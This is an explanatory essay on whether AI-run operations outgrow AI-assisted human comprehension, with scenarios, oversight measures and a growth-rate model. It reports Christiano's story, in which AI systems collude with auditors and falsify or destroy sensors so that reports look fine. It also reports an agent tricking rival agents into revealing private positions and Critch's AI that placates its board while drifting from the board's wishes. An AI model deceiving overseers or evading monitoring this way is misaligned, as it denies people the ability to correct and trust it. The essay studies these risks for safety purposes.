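# Whether the complexity of AI-run operations outgrows AI-assisted comprehension

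## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Firms and governments increasingly let AI systems buy and sell, approve or refuse requests, and write software without a person signing off each step. People also use AI to search the resulting records, which nobody could read in a lifetime, and to summarise them and flag what looks wrong. Automation gives people more to understand, while AI analysis makes it easier to understand. Whether people and their institutions end up with a better or worse grasp of what is done on their behalf depends on which effect is stronger, and researchers disagree about that.

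Suppose a retailer does its purchasing through AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, such as buying, trading or writing code. The retailer's agents make 5,000 deals an hour with its suppliers' agents for shelving, packaging, cleaning and freight. No manager approves individual deals. Another AI goes through the records and writes separate reports for the managers and a market regulator. The purchases are AI-run operations, a term for all transactions, decisions and production steps that AI systems carry out without a person approving each one.

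The case is hypothetical but close to current practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, notes that agents from the company Pactum already bargain with suppliers for Walmart within preset limits, while people still bargain for the suppliers. Pactum said in 2023 that its software had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once and had saved 3% on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Maersk and Vodafone also use such negotiators, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 180,000 trial negotiations with AI agents on both sides.

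### Volume, speed, complexity and opacity

Volume is the number of operations. Suppose the retailer doubles its stores and its agents now make 10,000 deals an hour, all from one price list and each independent of the rest. Reading every deal, at six minutes each, would take a thousand people working at once. But a random sample of a few thousand deals estimates the error rate about as well for ten million deals as for one million. The sample will probably miss a rare disaster, but otherwise the purchasing is about as easy to understand as before.

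Speed is how fast the operations run. The retailer could strike the same number of deals in a year but settle each in two seconds instead of two weeks. An auditor reviewing the deals in January would have the same work to do, but a manager would no longer have time to stop a bad one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work against AI agents, and that there may be nothing to roll back if an action is irreversible.

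Complexity is how many parts an operation has and how much they affect one another. It can grow even if the number and pace of deals stay the same, because the terms of one deal can start to depend on others. For example, the packaging supplier gives a discount if the freight agent gets a Tuesday slot, and the price of that slot depends on what other buyers ordered that morning. A sample of deals then misleads, because the reason for a price may lie in deals outside the sample. With 2,000 suppliers' agents, the retailer has only 2,000 relationships, but there are 1,999,000 pairs of agents that could influence each other.

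Opacity is the gap between what an overseer needs to know about operations and what the overseer can find out in time to act. It depends on the overseer as much as on the operations, so it can rise even when the purchasing doesn't change, for example when the only buyer who understood the rebates retires or a supplier insists on a confidentiality clause. It can also fall while complexity rises, if analysis tools improve faster, and most of the disagreement is about how often that happens.

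Interactional opacity arises from dealings among AI systems, even when people understand each system very well on its own. It can arise between firms simply because each keeps separate logs and monitoring and, by default, nobody combines them, as Reid and colleagues describe. Strategic complexity is added by someone who benefits from being hard to understand, such as a supplier who writes a rebate schedule with forty conditions. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, similarly distinguishes the opacity inherent in machine-learning models from opacity that serves a strategy. Bargaining agents may strengthen the motive for strategic complexity. PYMNTS reports that one entrant in the negotiation competition tricked opposing agents into revealing their private positions, and a supplier who has lost money that way has good reason to make its own agent harder to read.

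### Comprehension, and what falls short of it

Comprehension means being able to say why something happened, what would have changed it and what is likely next. Say the retailer's packaging bill jumps 8% in March. A manager who comprehends the jump can explain that two suppliers' agents reacted to the same freight price, that ordering a day later would have avoided it, and that it will probably happen again at the next holiday. AI-assisted comprehension is comprehension people reach with the help of AI that searches, summarises, explains or flags. Because people must do the comprehending, a reporting AI that blocks a bad deal without anyone learning why gives the firm some control but doesn't add to its comprehension.

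Comprehending an operation takes much more than having its data. Digital agents can preserve their tool calls, messages, memory updates and delegated tasks in great detail. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that someone still has to turn those records into evidence of what the agent did and under whose authority. An audit trail is a record from which a person can reconstruct a sequence of actions. Five thousand deals an hour produce an enormous log, but it may not provide an audit trail if half of every negotiation is stored on a supplier's server.

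A summary can also be true without showing the manager what to change, as in "Packaging costs rose because suppliers raised prices." Its content depends on what the reporting AI selected, and if that AI runs on the same model as the purchasing agents, it may have the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues warn of such correlated errors where language models evaluate other AI systems.

Verification is checking that a result meets a stated requirement without knowing what led to it. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent committed to $900. One line of code comparing the price with the budget would have caught this, though it wouldn't have explained why the agent did it. For many purchases, that check is enough. Easy verification is a serious reason to doubt that people need comprehension as often as they think.

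But a check covers only the requirement that someone thought to state. In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected outputs, yet never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Picking the right test seems to require some of the comprehension that people hoped to do without. Agents with open-ended tasks can also fail in more ways than anyone can list, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) judges reliable test coverage too expensive for most organisations that deploy them.

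### Operator, supervisor and public

The operator is the firm or agency that runs the AI, here the retailer. Its managers need to know whether the agents buy what the firm wants on good terms, and how to change the instructions if they do not. The managers can see more than anyone else because they hold their own agents' logs and settings, but they cannot see what happens inside the supplier.

A supervisor is a public body, such as a central bank or a market regulator, that watches an industry. It asks questions that span firms, for example whether the retailers' agents jointly squeeze small suppliers, or whether all of them would stop buying on the same day. To answer these, it needs comparable records from many firms. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems that people and companies have, so a supervisor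 may not even be able to tell whose agent struck a deal. The number of systems can also be a burden. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of more than 1,250 authorised medical devices that use AI. The regulator can review any one of them, but overseeing them all strains an agency that is losing staff.

The public includes shoppers, workers, small suppliers and voters. A supplier that loses its contract needs a reason it can dispute, and voters need to know enough to judge the rules. The public can lack this information even when the operator has it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this shallow opacity and gives the example of a bank that could find out the reasons for a decision but tells the customer only that the system has decided.

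Analysis can keep up for one overseer and fall behind for another. If the retailer buys an excellent analysis tool, its managers understand more but the regulator does not. Conversely, a regulator with records from forty retailers may see a pattern that no retailer could find in its own logs.

### The two answers and what would count for them

One answer is that comprehension falls behind, because AI multiplies operations and their interactions faster than people, even with AI's help, can turn the records into timely, usable explanations. The other is that comprehension keeps up or improves, because AI makes analysis so easy and leaves such full records that people can understand AI-run operations better than they understood the human work that preceded them.

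*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) puts this comparison in usable terms for one industry, AI research itself. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight people achieve. Chan and colleagues give plausible reasons why automation could narrow the gap or widen it. AI systems leave logs and intermediate outputs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and firms can monitor software continuously, while employees would object to such monitoring. Capable systems might also make fewer errors and so need less watching. But automated researchers produce more work for review per hour, their results may be harder to follow, and people who stop doing the work lose the close knowledge that helped them spot mistakes. Chan and colleagues do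 not say which effect is larger, and they call for data on the question.

A person clicking "approve" would be weak evidence that people understand what AI-run operations are doing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. More informative measures are coverage, the time it takes to reconstruct an event, the size of backlogs, and harms found late.

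Coverage is the share of operations, or of interactions among them, that someone has analysed to a stated standard. The figure depends heavily on which of the two is counted. If the reporting AI checked all 5,000 deals an hour against the price ceiling but examined none of the interactions among them, coverage would be 100% for deals and zero for interactions.

The time needed to reconstruct an event measures comprehension more directly. Reid and colleagues propose picking finished workflows at random, asking reviewers what happened, why, on what evidence and where someone could have stepped in, then recording how accurate the reviewers were and how long they took. That time is meaningful only when compared with the time available to act. Five days is fast enough for a yearly contract but too slow for goods that ship tomorrow.

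Escalation means passing a case flagged by an automated check to a person, and backlogs build up where these cases wait. If the retailer's checks escalate 1% of deals, reviewers receive 50 cases an hour. A team that clears 40 an hour is 240 cases behind after a day, so a new case waits six hours. After thirty days, a new case waits seven and a half days. A firm can shrink the backlog by flagging fewer cases or approving them without reading them, so Reid and colleagues would also track how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch.

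Harms found late are measured by the time between the start of a loss and its discovery. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than they would have in an even match. A retailer in that position could overpay on every deal for a year while each deal passed its budget check. The measure leaves out harms that no one has discovered. Public incident databases mostly hold failures that became news, and firms are reluctant to report less visible ones.

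If coverage shrinks, reconstruction slows, queues lengthen and discovery comes later as AI use grows, that supports the first answer. Improvement on the same measures supports the second. The cause of any decline still needs checking, because a retailer that lays off its auditors will show all these symptoms even if its purchasing is simple. Chan and colleagues note that organisations sometimes forgo affordable oversight to save money or through negligence. Secrecy can also produce these symptoms. A failure is evidence that complexity outgrew comprehension only if more staff, more candour and ordinary care would not have prevented it.

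### Why it matters when every AI does as its user wants

A system of AI agents can go wrong even if no agent malfunctions or deceives anyone and each does exactly what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which independent pricing algorithms, playing a repeated price-setting game, came to hold prices above the competitive level. Shoppers then pay more, though no firm told its agent to collude. To stop this, a regulator has to know what keeps prices high, because limiting how often prices change and banning shared software address different causes. More generally, people can collectively steer a system only if they can understand what it is doing. Some researchers expect far larger consequences. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could drift from what people want while each AI follows its instructions.

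Nobody has ever understood a modern economy as a whole, and shoppers buy coffee without knowing how it reached the shelf, so it is fair to ask how much people need to follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people need not review every action, but that a reviewer of consequential ones needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Coffee drinkers rely on such people somewhere along the supply chain. AI-run operations could leave fewer of them, or equip them far better.

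### What each kind of evidence can show

Scenarios can show that a path to incomprehensible operations is coherent and which steps it depends on, but not how likely it is. Formal arguments show more precisely what must follow from assumptions about how fast operations and analysis grow, but those assumptions remain open to dispute. Financial supervision before and after the 2008 crisis is a completed case in which products grew complicated and public bodies had to catch up. However, people built those products, and supervisors did not have today's AI to study them.

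Records from trading, software, public administration and payments are the most direct evidence, because they contain real backlogs, reconstructions and dated harms. But they leave out whatever nobody noticed, and AI's part in a failure is often hard to separate from other causes. Controlled experiments can separate it by giving only some people AI help, or by planting errors and counting how many the overseers find. These experiments are less realistic, however. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that the empirical research on overseeing AI consists mainly of controlled studies of artificial verification tasks, and a good score on an afternoon's task may be a poor guide to how the retailer's managers perform in their third month of watching the same screen.

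## Scenarios in which operations become incomprehensible, and the replies

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, published a short story about an economy that its owners stop understanding. The story is informal, but it goes step by step, so readers can see where and why comprehension fails.

### From a boom people understand to warnings they ignore

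At first AI runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and automated funds invest based on AI-written audits. Investors don't know whether they are in a bubble, but they can see solar farms going up, and the boom broadly makes sense to them.

Then people can no longer understand the designs. Nobody can explain why one robot is better than another, or how a factory trades cost against robustness. The case for an investment depends on odd forecasts, such as the future price of electricity. So people judge by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, the widgets sell, and American cities are unharmed in the war games.

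Judging AI systems by their results causes failures that people can repair, at least for a while. For example, an AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent fourth quarter with no revenue behind it. In one war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look reassuring.

People respond by auditing the auditors. They penalise an AI whenever they later discover a fraud, put cameras in the auditors' offices and back up each camera with a hundred others. The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives sound well informed because AI assistants supply their talking points. Under new rules, drone attacks are traced to whoever is responsible. People infer from their own safety that the rules work, but they can't explain how.

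The people in the story have superb AI tutors and are better educated than ever. They still fall behind, because the automated world changes faster than they can learn about it.

For a time, AI watchdogs can explain how an incident is part of a larger danger, and people act on their warnings. By the last stage, nobody can tell a real warning from an invented one, because a model trained to find frightening stories will always find some. Some AI auditors report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one but can never demonstrate it in terms a person can follow. Inspectors who take a factory apart find a lot of machinery whose purpose they can't work out. Eventually the machines falsify or destroy the sensors, and every report still looks fine even though people are dead or powerless.

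Christiano did not offer this story as his forecast. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of three scales, with alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its users want) harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected. He guessed that the change from a slightly weird world to runaway progress would take between 3 and 30 years, and the story is near the three-year end of that range. He thought a much slower change would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

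### What survives if the analysts are faithful

The machines in the story are misaligned. Their training has rewarded them for making sure that nobody reports trouble, whether or not there is any. Christiano had described the mechanism two years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error is very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and much worse at reaching ones that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. People can correct the measures at first, but as the system grows more complex, this becomes too hard for human reasoning, and they hand that job to trial and error as well.

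If the AI analysts are instead faithful, in that they tell overseers what they believe, including bad news, and answer follow-up questions honestly, much of the last stage would not occur. An inspector who asks whether a factory makes widgets or weapons gets a true answer, as far as the analyst knows. An auditor that can't demonstrate its worry can still give a probability, and overseers can judge how seriously to take it from the auditor's record over hundreds of cases. The first faithful system to notice a corrupted sensor reports it.

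The loss of comprehension is harder to eliminate than the catastrophe, because it requires only a fast and intricate economy, not misaligned machines. People stop following the factory designs before the catastrophe, while the designs are still good. Faithful tutors don't make anyone learn faster, and a truthful explanation of one purchase that depended on four hundred others may still be too long to read before the goods ship.

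Incomprehension may be tolerable. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer by running a model many times on random inputs, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice. This is a fair defence of judging by results, and it is strongest where errors show up soon and do little harm. Physicists can check a simulation against an experiment, but a defence ministry can't check its drones' plans against a real war before one begins.

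Faithful analysts can also all make the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that one unusual case can mislead many similar agents at once, so they all reach the same confident conclusion and none reports a problem. To the person monitoring them, the system appears to be working well. The hundred extra cameras in Christiano's story don't help if the same software interprets all of them. Using reviewers built on different models should reduce this risk. It is harder to establish that an analyst is faithful in the first place, because people most need help with the cases they can't check, and they can't test the analyst on those.

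### The production web and the price of a pause

Christiano posted his story soon after Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published a similar one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In Critch's version, companies adopt AI management software because those without it fall behind. Heavily automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities close deals faster, so they trade more and more with each other. They eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. To save time, they switch from banks to digital currencies.

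Regulators then struggle to work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, because there is no trail of ordinary payments to audit. Board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people or merely placate them. Under antitrust law, regulators look for harm to consumers, but consumers are getting very good bargains. Eventually the companies use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

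The regulators here have lost a record, not received one too complex to understand. In another version, Critch gives them better records. Some banks automate and keep pace with the companies, and governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries ask for less, attract the companies and boom, and the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch argues that competitive pressure leads to the same outcome whichever firm, bank or government takes each step.

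In the discussion of the post, Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't simply explain the situation to the board. Even if most other firms had gone astray, it would want people's help in avoiding an outcome that was terrible for everyone. Critch replied that by then the board would have told it to stop checking in. In Critch's scenario, the AI at first meets the directors regularly and takes their guidance, but they notice that the meetings make the company slower than its rivals and tell the AI to act without them. The AI may warn them that its decisions will follow their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

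Critch's reply gives a different cause from Christiano's story, in which people want to understand and can't. Critch's directors could have had an explanation but gave it up because of what a pause would cost. Better explanations would help them only if they took less time, whereas a law that slowed every company equally would help at once. If the test is whether ordinary care would have prevented the failure, the directors' failure is weak evidence that complexity outgrows comprehension, because it is a failure to cooperate that could happen even in an economy simple enough for any director to follow.

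Christiano didn't accept the reply. He thought that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. He also thought that looking after human interests would be only a tiny competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average, someone who saves 95% will lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third.) This suggests that a company could spend a few per cent on human purposes for a very long time before competition drove it out.

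That example is about money, however, and Critch's directors are short of time. How much time they need depends on whether the work must wait for them. The retailer whose agents make 5,000 deals an hour would lose thousands of deals if it stopped purchasing for every board meeting. But the AI can brief the board each Friday while the agents go on buying. The retailer would lose those deals if directors insisted on understanding decisions before they take effect. Understanding them beforehand matters most when the company can't reverse a mistake.

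Another participant guessed that the whole dispute depended on how much work a check-in takes. A board that drops a check-in one team could do in a couple of days is cutting costs, but if the check-in takes a large share of the human effort that went into training the system, the system may really have outgrown its overseers' ability to understand it. No one in the discussion had figures for the amount of work involved.

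Carl Shulman, who also took part, doubted that companies could race to disaster while governments looked on. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for over $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China for over $14 trillion. He argued that these governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much lesser reasons than human extinction, that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders, and that few enough governments were involved to make a bargain feasible. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually loosen their control of AI this century until humanity died out. Both positions rest on judgements about how great powers behave, and better tools for reading AI logs would do little to settle the disagreement.

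### Law, review and conversations between machines

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from companies to whole societies. They expect AI labour to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". However, they cite Christiano's 2019 essay for this claim, so it restates his scenario and doesn't independently support it.

They argue that citizens and courts can question a human official, but the way an AI reaches a government decision may be too complex for them to review meaningfully, and any review may depend on yet more AI. They think that if AI comes to dominate the drafting and interpretation of legislation, it might also favour rules that machines handle well over rules that people can read. Citizens would then need AI to navigate the law.

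A change can help people understand their own affairs while making it harder for others to oversee the system on their behalf. Suppose a tax code doubles in length while a free and faithful AI adviser becomes available to everyone. Most taxpayers would probably understand their own position better than they do today, since many now need a lawyer for that and those who can't afford one go without. Legislators would be worse off, because they have to judge what the whole code will do before they vote on it, and advice about one household's taxes doesn't tell them that.

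Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it, which would at least make this part of the argument measurable. They would also require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people could manage by themselves in law, institutional procedures and science. But they warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the motive to get around it. This is the same kind of loss that Critch attributes to pausing, except that here a country bears it.

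Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping* covers a 2026 paper by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. The paper describes networks of AI agents whose messages drift away from human language because other codes are more efficient. The agents still coordinate successfully, but an observer can't see how a decision emerged from the exchange, which Horvitz and West call interactional opacity. For example, the retailer's agent and a freight agent might settle on a Tuesday slot by exchanging numbers, and both firms could hold a perfect copy of those numbers without knowing what their agents had agreed about Wednesday.

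Firms can avoid that problem by insisting on readable messages, which Horvitz and West want researchers to encourage, though this would sacrifice some efficiency. They see a related difficulty when AI systems design and refine other AI systems, because people can measure the results while losing track of what produces them. Tech Edition reports that they want such systems to explain their work as they do it, and that they don't think overseers need every internal detail, since even partial understanding can reveal a risk before it becomes entrenched.

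Horvitz and West also fear that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". This could happen without great complexity or fierce competition. Christiano's characters reach a similar state, in which they are resigned to where they are heading and mostly happy.

### Advisers for everyone, and cheap bargaining

Optimists can reply that everybody could have one of the same faithful analysts. A lot of opacity exists because people can't afford help. A small supplier that loses its contract with the retailer can't pay someone to work through a rebate schedule with forty conditions, so it never learns which one it failed to meet. An AI adviser could read the schedule in seconds, point to the late deliveries in May and draft an appeal. Unlike a printed notice, it could also answer the supplier's questions until the explanation made sense.

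Advisers are also as easy to copy as buying agents. Whatever lets the retailer strike more deals should let its suppliers, customers and regulator examine more of them, though whether their capacity to examine deals grows as fast as the number of deals is a question for formal models. The advisers could also help with Critch's problem. One participant in the 2021 discussion argued that people with aligned AIs could have those AIs design AIs that cooperate, since each side would gain if the others did the same.

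*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) offers a positive vision along these lines. Its author, Seb Krier, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle side effects such as noise and pollution by bargaining if transaction costs are low. They are usually high because people must find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier suggests that AI agents working for individuals could lower these costs enough to make such bargaining possible on a large scale.

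Suppose the retailer wants lorries to unload at night beside 300 homes. Today the council would impose one rule on everyone, since 300 negotiations would cost more than the quiet is worth. If each household had an agent, light sleepers could hold out for better windows and everyone else could take a small payment. No household would have to understand anything beyond its own bargain. This possibility is awkward for the pessimists, who tend to assume that somebody must understand the whole operation. Markets have always worked without such a person, and Krier's proposal would extend that to matters that officials now decide.

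*The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists on markets with AI agents, likewise expects agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, and expects people who use them to trade the quality of a decision against the effort they save. A household that uses an agent to avoid thinking about lorries will probably understand its bargain less well than if it had haggled in person. The council now has 300 contracts to read instead of a single rule, so easier bargaining may give people more of what they want while giving overseers more to keep track of.

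### Institutions that set the pace, and the railways

The pessimistic scenarios also require operations to change quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep growing fast, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, the retailer can hand purchasing to agents only as fast as its accountants, insurers and suppliers adjust, and operations can't get years ahead of the organisations around them. That would put the world nearer the slow end of Christiano's range.

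This is reassuring only to the extent that companies keep the slow parts. An accountant who wants to see the invoices slows automation, but is also one of the people who understand it. The directors in Critch's scenario remove this kind of check. Laws, liability and insurance could discourage companies from removing it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

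Operations have outgrown their managers' control before, and the managers have regained it. James Beniger's *The Control Revolution* (1986) describes how steam power sped up the American economy in the nineteenth century until its managers lost track of it. Railways mislaid freight cars for months at a time. In October 1841 two passenger trains of the Western Railroad collided head-on between Worcester and Albany, killing two people and injuring seventeen. The company responded by splitting the line into divisions, making named managers responsible for each and requiring regular reports up a chain of command. The telegraph then let dispatchers learn where trains were before they arrived. Beniger describes the same pattern in wholesale trade, factories and consumer marketing, where each crisis led to new bureaucracy and new information technology.

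Railway companies caught up with their own complexity partly by making their operations easier to oversee. Station agents filled in standard forms that omitted most of what they knew and recorded only the few figures headquarters could use. In 1883 the companies replaced dozens of local times with a few time zones. Standard contract terms and readable messages might do the same for AI agents, reducing the complexity directly so that overseers need not wait for better analysis.

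The precedent is weaker as a forecast. The recovery took decades, while Christiano's story covers about three years. A head-on collision is also obvious, and the railway bears much of the cost, whereas agents that overpay by 2% leave no obvious sign. Beniger is also writing about control, which requires less than comprehension does. A dispatcher could keep two trains apart without knowing why traffic was so heavy that week.

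### The premises of the pessimistic argument

The pessimists don't all rely on the same premises. Christiano's catastrophe requires AI reviewers that people can't trust. Critch's could happen even with fairly trustworthy reviewers, but only if pausing is expensive and rivals fail to reach an agreement. The argument that people will lose comprehension requires only the first two premises in the table, plus the last one if that loss is to be a concern.

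| Premise | Is it empirical? |
|---|---|
| AI-run operations, and the ties among them, grow faster than AI-assisted analysis of them. | Yes. Coverage, backlogs and reconstruction times bear on it. |
| People can't absorb even honest explanations in time to act. | Yes. Experiments can measure what people grasp and how long they take. |
| Checks on results miss harms that matter. | Partly. How often harm gets past a check is a matter of fact, but which harms matter is not. |
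| The AI reviewers are unfaithful, or make the same mistakes as the AI they review. | Yes, though testing is hardest where people can't check the answers themselves. |
| Companies and countries that pause to understand lose so much ground that they stop pausing. | Yes. It depends on the price of a pause, which nobody in the 2021 exchange measured. |
| Rivals can't agree to slow down together. | Partly. Past agreements are evidence, but the outcome also depends on choices that leaders have yet to make. |
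| Institutions adapt too slowly to catch up. | Yes, but for AI it is still a forecast, and the railways are one case against it. |
| Losing comprehension is bad even if the results stay good. | No. This is a judgement about what people should value. |

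## Formal arguments about the two rates

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that AI-run operations, and the ties among them, grow faster than AI-assisted analysis of them. The algebraic model below uses deliberately simple assumptions to illustrate what this comparison depends on.

### A model of coverage

Suppose the number of operations (deals, for example), N, grows by a factor a each year, and the amount people need to understand grows as Nᵏ. If the operations are independent, k is 1, and doubling the deals doubles the amount to understand. If every pair of operations matters, k is 2, and doubling the deals roughly quadruples it. The resources needed to analyse one unit (a deal, or a pair of deals) fall by a factor b each year, while the overseer's total resources stay the same.

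Each year, the budget then buys b times as much analysis as the year before, and the amount to analyse grows by a factor of aᵏ. Coverage therefore changes by a factor of b/aᵏ each year, and the overseers are catching up if this factor is above 1.

Two estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, can stand in for a and b. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the amount of AI agent work the chips sold so far could support grew 4.6-fold in a year.

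If operations are independent, coverage rises 2.8-fold a year (13/4.6), so a retailer that can analyse 1% of its deals today could analyse all of them in about four and a half years. If every pair of operations matters, coverage falls 39% a year (13/4.6²) and halves about every 17 months. The two rates balance when the exponent k is about 1.68 (log 13 / log 4.6).

Estimating k is much harder than estimating a or b. Operations can be linked and still have a k of 1. If each purchasing agent reacts to five others regardless of the market's size, the number of ties grows only as fast as the number of agents. A public price can have a similar effect. If 2,000 agents book freight at one posted price, each is tied only to that price, which makes 2,000 ties, while private deals between them could create 1,999,000. An analyst still has to explain why the price moved, but can often do that from total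 orders. If what matters is how groups of three agents affect each other, k is 3, and coverage falls to about an eighth each year.

Coverage also gives every pair equal weight. Most pairs of purchasing agents will never affect each other, and an analyst who can guess which ones do may learn nearly everything useful by analysing 1% of the pairs. Low coverage is dangerous mainly when nobody suspects a rare but important link.

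The result changes a lot with the inputs. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year, on problems from one mathematics contest, to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance. The value of *a* is similarly uncertain. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the year that Li studied, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about 10-fold a year.

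| Inputs | a | b | Yearly change in coverage if k = 1 | Yearly change if k = 2 | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent capacity and average price fall | 4.6 | 13 | 2.8 | 0.61 | 1.68 |
| Price fall when AI first reaches a score | 4.6 | 75 | 16 | 3.5 | 2.83 |
| Price fall two years later | 4.6 | 4.7 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| Slowest of the earlier price estimates | 4.6 | 3.2 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
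| Growth of raw computing power | 2.6 | 13 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.68 |
| Growth of token demand | 10 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 1.11 |

Coverage of pairs rises in two of the six rows, so the pessimists' premise could be false even for tightly linked operations. In one row, coverage falls even though the operations are independent. None of the values of a is a count of operations, because an agent may make one deal a day or thousands, and some of the new capacity runs AI that reviews other AI.

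### Operators buy the same cheap AI

The main objection to the model is that it applies the fall in AI prices only to overseers. If operators spend the same amount every year and AI is their only cost, N also grows 13-fold a year, and coverage changes by a factor of 13/13ᵏ. Coverage then stays the same if operations are independent (k = 1), but falls to a thirteenth of its previous level each year if every pair of operations matters (k = 2).

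More generally, if operators' spending grows by a factor s each year and overseers' spending by a factor m, coverage changes by a factor of mb/(sb)ᵏ. When k is 1, b cancels out and leaves m/s, so coverage of independent operations rises only if spending on analysis grows faster than spending on operations, however cheap AI gets. When k is 2, the factor is m/(s²b), so cheaper AI lowers coverage. If operators' spending stayed flat, overseers would have to multiply theirs by 13 each year to keep coverage steady.

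The number of agents depends a lot on which models operators choose. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years' production of AI hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. On a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If all of them did nothing but watch these agents, each would have to follow the work of 80 full-time employees.

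Some evidence suggests that use grows as prices fall. Epoch AI says efficiency gains make new uses of AI worth paying for. It estimates that the supply of tokens grows only about 3.4-fold a year, compared with the 10-fold growth in demand, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports far faster growth inside one company, measuring researchers' use at the prices outside customers would pay. Twelve such doublings would multiply use by 4,096, so this pace can't last long.

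However, AI is rarely an operator's only cost. The retailer needs only so many shelves, and cheaper negotiation doesn't give it more lorries. Its purchasing may therefore grow much more slowly than the price of AI falls. The first model would then apply, and overseers would gain. The objection is more serious for trading, software and advertising, which have few physical limits. Li and Bye don't settle whether demand will grow fast enough to use all the new hardware. If it doesn't, spare capacity should make analysis even cheaper.

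The budget for checking may also change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how firms set it. A firm pays the full cost of its own checking, but others get some of the benefit, through precedents, tools and shared knowledge about safety. If the firm skips the checks, others bear part of the harm. So firms check too little. In the model, a firm's best budget for checking rises with the share of the harm it must pay for and with the number of agents it runs. A retailer that is liable for its agents' mistakes would therefore spend more on checks as it runs more agents. If it had little liability, its budget would fall towards the minimum.

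### When flagged cases reach people

In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of verifying a task is the verifier's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the true outcome to emerge and divided by the verifier's experience. Computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but doesn't appear in this formula, so the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check widens as computing power grows. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that AI can't do the checking, which Catalini and colleagues later relax.

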